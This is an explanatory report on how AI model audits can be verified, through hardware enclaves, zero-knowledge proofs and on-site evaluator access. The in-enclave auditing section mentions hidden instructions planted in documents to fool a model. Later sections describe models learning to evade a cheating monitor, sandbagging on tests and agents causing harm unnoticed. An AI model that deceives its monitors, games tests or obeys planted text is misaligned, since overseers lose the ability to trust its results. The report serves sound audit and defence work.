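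Even the slow version would be affordable for an audit. If 500 answers average 400 tokens each, producing them would take about 30 hours and cost about $11.60 in the enclave, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. Limited memory was the more serious problem. Because of it, the researchers had to test a compressed model in the enclave, which probably explains part of the drop in accuracy, since the GPU ran the model at 16 bits.

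In their design, an enclave compresses the original weights and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two versions. Outsiders would then not have to recreate the compressed copy themselves, which Liu and Tsai found difficult. But the score is still for the compressed copy, so a developer that serves the full model would be relying on an approximation.

The same design could help the hospital after the audit. An enclave that answers users' questions first fetches the audit's record from a transparency log and loads a model only if its hash matches. It then attaches a signed statement to each answer, linking the model, the audit score, the question and the answer. The hospital could keep these statements and use them in a dispute if a patient came to harm.

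Realistic audits often involve more than two parties. The institute has questions, the developer has weights, a separate provider may run the model, and the hospital has patients' records. So far, engineers have written a new protocol for each arrangement. *Cove*, a framework from 2026, breaks the work into standard steps that engineers can connect. Each step produces a signed report for the next. For example, one step might certify a model's score, and another might serve only a model with that certificate. The framework also lets two parties check each other's capabilities without revealing their models. In a demonstration, *Cove* ran a confidential benchmark on Intel enclaves.

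Hospitals can already try something similar. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that runs medical AI models on real clinical data in Google's enclaves. The model's developer doesn't see the data, and the hospital doesn't see the model's code. A hospital could use such a service to test how well a model performs on its own patients' data, which can't be learned from a general list of 500 questions.

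### Google's double-blind test

In August 2026, Google announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present it as the first of its kind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. OpenMined agrees, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the 2024 pilot, which used a public model and public data, did not reach that milestone.

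Two outside bodies separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had kept in reserve and that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

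The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and a single H100. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submissions and approvals. In the AVERI test, AVERI's own staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them.

Trask and colleagues did not report scores, the number of prompts or the running time. They give the enclave's overhead as less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, which the report on the 2024 pilot also cites. Nobody measured the overhead in either test. The figure may well be about right, since it is close to the slowdowns Allen and colleagues report for the same chip. But this test used only one chip, and the largest models need many working together.

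Trask and colleagues are frank about three weaknesses:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it used only permitted functions. It knew this and accepted the setup.
- Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system and the hashes that users should expect, and an outside party has validated the process that builds it. But outsiders can't recreate the individual builds, because each one uses a private signing key.
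- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The announcement by Isaac and colleagues mentions none of this. It states flatly that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the operating system and helped verify the enclave. To read AVERI's prompts, it could in principle have hidden an instruction in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, built an altered operating system or vouched for an unprotected machine. There is no sign that it did any of these, and each would have required deliberate deception by Google's staff. Trask and colleagues explain that a cloud company normally has to collude with the chip's maker to defeat an enclave. That holds only when users can check the software and the attestation themselves, and AVERI could only partly do so.

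The test was still an improvement on sending the prompts through Google's ordinary service, because the enclave made accidental leaks much less likely. Accidental leaks may be a greater danger to a benchmark than deliberate ones, since few companies would risk a scandal to gain a few points. But the enclave gave much weaker protection against deliberate access by Google, so AVERI still partly relied on Google to keep the questions secret.

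Unless AVERI had a logged hash of the public model, it also had to take Google's word that customers get the version it tested.

Google risked much less than the evaluators, because its weights never left its own cloud. A harder test would use a machine that belongs to neither side, an operating system that outsiders can rebuild, and reports that the evaluator verifies directly with Intel and Nvidia. An outsider's account of the test would also help, because half of the thirty people who signed the technical report work for Google, and the lead author works for both Google and OpenMined.

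Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does. A hospital's developer that wanted such a test would probably spend most of its time on legal work.

### Physical attacks

An enclave's encrypted data is held in memory chips outside the processor. Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, show that Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that even a cloud provider that physically inspected the memory couldn't recover the data.

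All three attacks require physical access to the machine. The attacker places a small, cheap circuit board between the processor and a memory module to monitor or redirect the traffic between them. She also needs substantial control over the machine's ordinary software, which the company running it already has.

WireTap and TEE.fail work because data written twice to the same place in memory is encrypted the same way both times. An attacker who knows some of the data can learn which encrypted patterns correspond to which values. Battering RAM instead redirects some of the processor's requests to a different part of the memory, so the attacker can read protected data or put old data back.

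An attacker who can read memory during a test breaks confidentiality, because both the weights and the questions are there. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered keys that Intel machines use for attestation, which breaks integrity too. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software on any computer. The institute would send its nonce, receive a valid signature with the right nonce and the expected hashes, and then upload its questions to an ordinary machine with no protection. The attacker needs to open only one machine to get a key, and can use it until the chip's maker cancels it.

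Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears hackers, but it is less reassuring when the owner of the building has a stake in the result. Google ran its test in its own data centre, using the newer kind of Intel enclave, which TEE.fail attacked.

Gloria Z thinks cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee in normal circumstances, but that a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty should expect attacks like these. In the hospital's case, the machine should belong to a cloud company with no interest in either side. It shouldn't be in the institute's own basement, where the institute could steal the weights.

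Other attacks need only software. Several, including Spectre and Foreshadow, exploit shortcuts that processors take to save time. Another lowers the processor's voltage until it makes mistakes that reveal a key. Chip makers have repaired many of these flaws. The signed report includes the version of the chip's internal software, so the institute can refuse a machine that lacks the latest repairs.

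### Running the same test on several makers' chips

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test separately on different companies' enclaves, so that each reader can choose whose attestation to believe. Suppose the institute runs its 500 questions on machines with Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves and gets scores of 451, 451 and 450, a difference that rounding on different chips could easily cause. A hospital that trusts Intel but not Amazon can use the Intel score. A hospital that doesn't fully trust any of the three companies can require all three scores, so that a forger would have to break three different designs.

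Running the test on more chips makes the score harder to fake, but the weights and the questions are now in three places, and a thief needs to break into only one of them. Using the extra chips makes most sense when one side's secrets are about to lose their value, for example if the institute plans to publish the questions next month and the model's weights are already public.

OpenMined's 2024 pilot and Google's test also depended on the same chip maker. The pilot used an AMD processor and Google's test used an Intel one, but both ran the main computation on Nvidia's H100, so a flaw in Nvidia's enclave could have undermined both.

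### Putting the auditor in the enclave

In the tests so far, the enclave contained the model under examination. It could also contain the examiner. The developer in the hospital example promises to retest its model after every update, but it won't let outsiders read the internal records that would prove this. An open-weight language model could read them inside an enclave:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a question, such as whether the company retested after each update this month. They also agree on the open model that will answer it and on the exact instructions and code, and both sign the plan.
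2. The developer checks the enclave's report and uploads its encrypted records.
3. The model reads the records, and a simple program lets only a "yes" or a "no" out of the enclave.

The last step limits leaks to at most 52 bits a year by releasing only one yes-or-no answer a week, however badly the model behaves inside the hardware. The institute gets an answer about records it may never see, and the developer doesn't have to trust a human reader to keep secrets.

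Both sides can study an open model beforehand, so it is easier to trust but also easier to fool. A dishonest developer could run the same model on its own computers and keep rewording its records until it got a "yes". It might also hide instructions to the model in a document. Bicakci's design for judging grant applications faces the same problem, since applicants could hide instructions in white text on a white page. The design strips out hidden text and records anything suspicious before the model reads the application. The institute could also have the plan list several open models and let the enclave pick one at random at the last moment, because a text that fools one model may not fool the others.

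An honest developer also needs protection from mistakes. The model might wrongly report a missed test because someone misspelled a product's name in a log. The developer should then be able to submit the missing context or propose a follow-up question, and have the enclave run the check again. If both sides have to sign the new question, the institute can't use the appeal to widen its inquiry.

A harder problem is that the model reads only what the developer uploads. If the developer leaves out embarrassing records, the model will still answer "yes", and the answer will be genuine but misleading. Someone with access to the developer's systems therefore has to confirm that the records are complete, and check again periodically. The enclave could make these checks shorter and less frequent. So far the idea has reached only the demonstration stage.

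### Doing without trusted chips

Enclave reports also give an incomplete picture of what a whole data centre is doing. Each report describes only the software inside its enclave, and the same machine may be running other software outside it. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of the computing power of 10,000 AI chips, hidden in this way, would take about 100 days to reach the training limit in one proposed treaty.

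Rival governments may not trust the chips at all. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip without adding any parts, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore proposes a system in which neither side relies on the other's chips. One side, the prover, owns the data centre, and the other, the verifier, wants to check what happens there.

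1. Simple devices on the network cables of the AI servers hash all the traffic that passes through. The hashes go to both sides, while the data stay in the building. The prover recomputes the hashes to make sure that the devices have sent nothing else.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a sealed-off set of computers inside its own facility.
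3. Some of these computers belong to the prover and some to the verifier. Each side's machines check the data against the hashes and repeat the original computation.
4. The two sets of machines compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. If they don't, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

The verifier's computer handles secret data during the check, but it can send messages only through a channel that the prover monitors. The parts both sides have to inspect are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Each side has to trust only its own computers and the physical security of the site.

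Random checks suit this situation because a government that breaks a treaty usually wants to hide it. The verifier needs to catch the government only once, so the government has to evade every check. The earlier formula for sampling a provider's answers also applies here, as long as the devices capture all of the traffic.

The verifier's computer could leak one bit of information by choosing whether to report a false disagreement. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of such faults. Honest errors are a more awkward problem. If a check fails, nobody can tell at first whether someone cheated or a memory chip malfunctioned, and a treaty could collapse over a technical fault. The draft calls for a procedure to settle such cases but doesn't supply one.

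Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants it to fit existing AI hardware and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It would also need guards, regular inspections and computations that produce the same result each time. Those requirements might be reasonable for a treaty between the United States and China, but they are too demanding for a hospital that wants to check one model's score. Cankaya would replace the sealed-off computers with zero-knowledge proofs if those ever become practical enough.

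## Proving a result with cryptography

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer runs the model on its own machines and attaches to the result a proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer, even years later. But in November 2026, two of the fastest systems needed roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing to produce the proof as to produce the answer, whereas an enclave adds a few percent.

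Such a proof should have three properties:

- Completeness: an honest developer can always produce a proof that passes the check.
- Soundness: a developer making a false claim has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the claim itself reveals.

Cryptographers call a proof of this kind a zkSNARK if it is also short and needs no back and forth.

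### Turning a network into equations

A neural network mostly multiplies numbers and adds them up. Proof systems can handle both operations, but only with whole numbers, and most weights are fractions. The developer therefore converts the model to fixed-point arithmetic, which means multiplying every number by a scale factor, such as 1,000, and rounding.

Suppose one unit of the network has weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and receives the inputs 0.8 and 0.4. It should compute 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3. In fixed-point arithmetic with a scale of 1,000, this becomes 500 × 800 − 250 × 400 = 300,000. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the developer divides by 1,000 once and gets 300, which represents 0.3.

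Proof systems can't divide and round directly, but they can check a division that somebody else has done. To divide *a* by *c*, the developer supplies a quotient *b* and a remainder *r*, and the system checks that

*a* = *b* × *c* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *c*.

If *a* is 300,450 and *c* is 1,000, only *b* = 300 and *r* = 450 pass. Conditions like these are called constraints, and the developer has to write the whole model as a long list of them.

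A missing constraint can let a developer prove a false result without breaking any cryptography. If the programmer forgot to require that *r* be smaller than *c*, a dishonest developer could enter *b* = 0 and *r* = 300,450. The equation would still hold, and the rest of the network would use 0 instead of 300.

Other operations need their own constraints. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, so the result *m* for an input *x* is the larger of *x* and 0. The developer supplies *m*, and the system checks that (*m* − *x*) × *m* = 0, which means *m* must be either *x* or 0. It also checks that *m* is at least as large as both. For exponentials, the system checks that the input and output appear together in a table prepared in advance. Greater precision needs a larger table, which makes the proof slower.

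The numbers also wrap around, like the hours on a clock, because proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime. If the prime were 97, the system could not distinguish 112 from 15, so a cheat could claim that 3 times 5 is 112. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A single sum inside a large model can reach 500 million, so its proofs must also show that every quantity stays within limits that prevent wrapping.

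### Why the check is quick

Solberg estimates that running a 32-billion-parameter model on 16,384 tokens involves about 600 billion numbers. Checking every constraint separately would take longer than running the model. Proof systems avoid this by encoding the numbers in polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2.

The developer commits to these polynomials. If all the constraints hold, two polynomials built from them are identical. If even one constraint fails, the two differ, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. The checker therefore compares them at one random point. If the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and there are 2¹²⁰ points to choose from, the probability that a false claim passes is at most 2²⁰ / 2¹²⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a million trillion trillion.

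The developer must not know the point before committing, or it could choose polynomials that happen to agree there. In practice, it hashes its commitments and uses the hash as the point, which anyone can recompute. To get zero knowledge, it also mixes in random numbers that mask the values it reveals.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work at once. A chain of hashes ties each layer's output to the next layer's input. Checking the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds.

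### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended such proofs to a model's training. Their system, ZkAudit, works like this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the model will see the examples, because a developer that picks the order can influence what the model learns.
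3. The developer trains the model, beginning with random weights or a public model, and proves that it computed every update correctly.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Somebody sends an audit question, written as a program that takes the data and weights as inputs.
6. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

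The developer could instead run the training jointly with the auditors on encrypted data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that for a network with just eight layers, protecting the process against dishonest participants might require sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

The ZkAudit experiments used small models: a film recommender and versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters in its standard size. For the standard size, proving one training step on a single image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision. The proof was 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to check. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead of always rounding down raised one classifier's accuracy from 59.1% to 70.4%.

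Researchers estimated that a provable training run that came within 1% of ordinary accuracy cost as little as $282. They estimated the cost because they trained the models in full but did not produce every proof.

They also priced three kinds of audit:

- A censorship audit checks whether a recommender ranks an item lower than the model's own scores imply. The program compares the item with a random sample of others. With 600 samples, costing $0.42, the estimated rank is within 5 percentage points of the truth with at least 90% confidence. Getting within 1 point takes 14,979 samples and costs $10.59.
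- A copyright audit checks that no training image is too similar to a particular work. For a set of 1,020 flower pictures, this cost $108, or about 10 cents per picture.
- A counterfactual audit asks how the recommendations would have differed if the inputs or settings had been different. The developer has to train the model twice, and the audit cost $8,456.

The copyright audit is less conclusive than it sounds, because the result depends on the chosen similarity measure and cut-off, and a redrawn picture might pass. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. The comparison flatters their method, since a financial audit covers a whole company and theirs covers one model trained on 900,000 film ratings.

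### Publishing a score with its proof

The hospital mainly wants to know whether the model earned its score of 92%, and proving that takes much less work than proving how the model was trained. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposes that developers publish test scores with proofs that a model with fixed, private weights achieved them.

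In the hospital's case, the developer would prove that the committed model produced the 500 answers and that an agreed grading program accepted 460 of them. If the test needs a human grader, the developer can publish the answers with their proofs and let a pharmacist do the grading.

However, the developer has to see the institute's questions to run the model and build the proof. The proof keeps the developer's weights secret but not the questions, so an institute that wants to reuse its questions is better off with an enclave.

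Suppose the institute asks each of the 500 questions twice and every proof takes 200 seconds. The 1,000 proofs then take 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, on one machine. Twenty machines would finish in under three hours. That is fast enough for an audit done once per version of the model, but a nurse can't wait over three minutes for a proof before acting on an answer.

### FlashProve and Sable

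Until recently, 200 seconds would have been quick for a proof involving a large model. Solberg mentions that the 2024 system zkLLM took up to fifteen minutes to produce a proof for models with 13 billion parameters. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

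Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presents a much faster system called FlashProve. Anthropic built it with researchers from several universities and companies and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 16 billion of them for each token.

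Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. Before the first proof, the developer spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

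Solberg's system, Sable, came out the same month. It handles much longer texts than FlashProve but doesn't hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters, all used for every token |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
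| Proving time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |

The slowdowns in the table are not directly comparable, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against a widely used serving program and Solberg measured Sable against software written for the project.

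At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 requests that each fill the 1,024-token limit would take about 2.6 hours on one chip instead of 56. The proofs would total 19 gigabytes. Checking them one after another would take 4.7 hours, longer than producing them. But checking a proof on a single thread takes only 21 seconds, so 24 threads working on different proofs could finish in about 15 minutes if they didn't slow each other down.

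That calculation depends on what each proof covers. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after a given text. This is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is one letter, but not for a paragraph of advice about insulin. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but it then accepts tokens that the model did not rank highest. Solberg points out that a reply cut short still passes the check, so the nurse might never see a warning in the last sentence. Sable also proves that the reply ended where it should and that the model picked its tokens with an agreed random seed.

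Sable costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable therefore suits auditors of open-weight models, but not the hospital's developer. FlashProve doesn't hide a model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights.

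Another company, Attestable, claims speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that as of August 12 outsiders couldn't rerun Attestable's benchmarks, and that nobody could review the soundness of its proof system because the company hadn't described it.

### Checking the proof software

A hospital that relies on a proof has to trust the program that checks it, and a forgotten constraint can be very hard to find. Anthropic's team tried to rule out such mistakes with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They wrote one version of the checker in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

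This version is slow, so the team also wrote a fast one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. An expert still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the right claim, though this is a much smaller job than reviewing all the code.

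The cryptography has its own assumptions. FlashProve and Sable rely mainly on hash functions. One version of ZkAudit needs public numbers that people have to generate jointly in advance. More than 75 people took part. They could forge proofs if all of them kept their secrets and colluded, but one honest participant is enough to prevent this.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a whole-number version of a model, while ordinary services run models with floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version picked a different token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At these rates, a reply of several hundred tokens is very likely to contain at least one mismatch. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering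 You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position.

An honest developer that serves the floating-point model would therefore often be unable to prove its answers. It could use FlashProve's looser check, but that would make it easier to substitute another model. A better solution is to serve the whole-number version, so that the nurses use exactly the same model that the institute tests and the developer uses in its proofs.

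Solberg wrote serving software to show that this is practical. For one user, it produced tokens slightly faster than a common 8-bit version of the model, but for 32 users at once it ran at 79% of that version's speed. It was also much slower to start answering long prompts. The whole-number version loses some quality. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two other models scored up to 1.6 points lower than the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and up to 1.7 points lower on school mathematics. The hospital might accept that loss if the 92% in the brochure is the whole-number version's score.

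Some developers may want such proofs for their own protection. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Such a proof would let a company detect tampering with its model by an employee or intruder.

### Proving a random part

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by giving up some soundness. In this kind of sampling-based proof, the provider commits to the intermediate values of a computation and the checker examines only a few random parts, so a provider that cheats on one answer will often go undetected.

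This can be acceptable for two reasons. First, customers ask many questions. If each dishonest answer has only a 1% chance of exposing the provider, a provider that gives 1,000 of them has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

The other reason is that the provider would be penalized if it were caught. Cheating pays only if the saving per answer is larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty. A provider that saves one cent per answer and risks a $100,000 contract would gain nothing from cheating even if the chance of exposure were one in ten million. This assumes that somebody can enforce the penalty and that the provider isn't about to go out of business.

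Neither reason helps much with a single important claim. If a developer faked 40 of the 500 answers to raise its score from 420 to 460, and each faked answer had a 1% chance of being exposed, the developer would be caught only a third of the time. Catching it 95% of the time would require a chance of about 7% per answer. When a single answer is disputed after a patient is harmed, only a full proof would help.

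*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, uses random checks for a different purpose, to let providers prove the floating-point computation they actually run. The proof checks that each sampled step falls within the range that ordinary rounding allows, so providers don't need a whole-number version of the computation.

Song acknowledges that, with the default settings, a provider can skip or falsify just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. A provider that used a smaller model for a whole answer would fail, because all of the computation would be wrong. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

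These numbers are far higher than the 59 checks that were enough to catch a provider substituting 5% of its answers, because in that case the hospital chose which answers to check. Here the provider gets its sample by hashing its own commitment, so it can change a random number in the commitment and try again in private until the sample misses every fault. Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 samples all miss with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even after 2⁶⁴ attempts the provider's chance of avoiding detection is at most 2⁻⁴¹. The total of 315 comes from taking 105 samples in each of three groups. If an outsider supplies a random number after the provider has committed, 153 samples are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

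Song's proofs are still slow, even with sampling. With 153 samples, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

At the end of the month, the hospital could also sample 59 whole answers from those it had saved and ask the developer for a full proof of each. The developer could not produce a valid proof for an answer that came from another model. At FlashProve's speed, 59 proofs would take about nine minutes. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version, and FlashProve would have to check complete replies strictly, which it doesn't yet do.

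### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of the brochure's score doesn't cover the answers that nurses get afterwards. The hospital needs proofs of those answers too, and has to check that these proofs refer to the same commitment as the score. Even then, the proofs cover only the computation that the developer wrote as constraints. If a filter outside the proof deletes a warning from the model's correct answer, the proof will still be valid.

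Proving which data a model was trained on is harder. ZkAudit prevents a developer from committing to one dataset and training on another, but nobody can prove every update for a large language model. The latest version of Apertus, the Swiss open model, was trained on 4 trillion additional tokens. At the 110 tokens per second FlashProve reaches for answers, one chip would take more than 1,100 years to prove that training, and training requires about three times as much computation per token as answering.

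A complete proof of training would show the hospital that the model learned only from the committed data, apart from whatever its starting weights already contained. But it wouldn't show whether the data were genuine. The developer could have included fake medical records or reworded copies of the 500 questions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against deliberately corrupted data.

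Proofs don't reveal hidden runs either. A developer can prove a score for each of ten versions of the model and publish only the best, unless it has to log every test beforehand.

A proof also cannot establish that the questions cover the drugs the ward uses, or that the grading program treats a missing kidney warning as a failure. A pharmacist still has to check both. Most of the company's promises about its own conduct are not computations, so a proof cannot show that the company kept them. A developer could prove that a file of incident reports contains no unresolved case, but an employee may have decided not to report an incident. An auditor would have to talk to the staff to find that out.

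## Letting outside evaluators work inside the company

The hospital's developer promises to retest its model after every update. To check this, the institute sends two people to work in the developer's offices for a month. They count 40 updates from the past year in the system that installs them, but find test results for only 31. The developer may have skipped the other nine tests, or an engineer may have saved the results in the wrong folder, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the engineer.

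In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work roughly this way. The evaluators learned things they could not have learned by testing a public model, but the companies limited what the evaluators could tell others.

### What the model's answers don't show

Some audit questions are about how a model was trained. Developers often use a program to grade a model's answers, then reinforce the ones that score well. If the program gives higher grades to confident answers, the model learns to leave out uncertainty. A nurse who asks about a dose sees only a confident answer, but an evaluator with the training records can read the grading rule and count how often it rewarded confident mistakes.

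Training can also hide a problem instead of fixing it. If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore proposes in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that evaluators study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be hiding evidence of worse ones.

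Companies also use models that they haven't released to customers, and their staff may already be letting these models write code and run experiments. METR wants evaluators to find out whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) could do serious harm inside a company without anyone noticing.

Evaluators also need inside access to assess security. The hospital can't learn from the model's answers who can copy its weights, or whether an engineer who left in March can still log in. It also can't learn from them whether managers overrule their safety staff.

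Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and treating the result as if it covered the whole. An institute makes this error if it finds the model safe and concludes that the developer is careful.

### From black-box access to an employee's badge

In 2024, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending prompts to a model is a poor way to find its worst behavior. An evaluator limited to this "black-box" access has to guess which prompts will make the model misbehave. An evaluator with the weights can calculate which change to a prompt makes a forbidden answer more likely, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its safety training had hidden. The paper also argued that auditors should see materials such as documentation, training data and internal test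 results.

Companies worried that giving outside evaluators access would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues replied that evaluators could work on the company's premises or through restricted connections, under legal agreements. The arrangements of 2026 look a lot like what they described.

Access now comes in several degrees:

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
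| Black-box | The model's answers | A measure of how the model behaves on chosen questions |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's hidden workings, such as the reasoning it writes before answering | Signs that the model is cheating or holding back on a test |
| White-box | The weights and the values computed inside the model | Stronger attacks, further training, and study of why the model gave an answer |
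| Documents | Unredacted reports and written replies from the developer | The evidence behind the developer's claims |
| On-site | Internal code, logs and conversations with staff | A view of what the company does from day to day |
| Employee-like | Roughly what a member of staff could open, without a separate request each time | The chance to follow a lead that nobody expected |

An evaluator can have one kind of access without another. Someone might interview staff for weeks and never touch the weights.

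METR's own work moved down this table in little more than a year. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it had another AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

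Evaluators next gained access to documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both can judge whether the missing passages matter. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents.

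More access doesn't always mean more assurance, though. The institute's two visitors could have badges for every door and still learn little if they believed everything they were told. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to capture this:

- **AAL-1** is the best that current practice achieves. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can speak mainly about one particular system.
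- **AAL-2** adds more non-public information, leans less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions and wider coverage of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

In the hospital's case, an AAL-1 audit might check the 31 test results the developer handed over. At AAL-2, the institute might get the list of 40 updates directly from the installation system and question the engineers. At AAL-4, it would also have to establish that nobody had deleted an update from the list. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable models in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the two highest levels can't be achieved yet, for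 technical and organisational reasons.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most ambitious assessment so far ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If models help build better models, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, that staffing comes to roughly half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

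METR calls the access unprecedented in its account of the assessment, the first part of which is available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic provided figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the computing power each area used. METR also saw test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's forecasts for future ones, and the company's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of the unreleased models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October.

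METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

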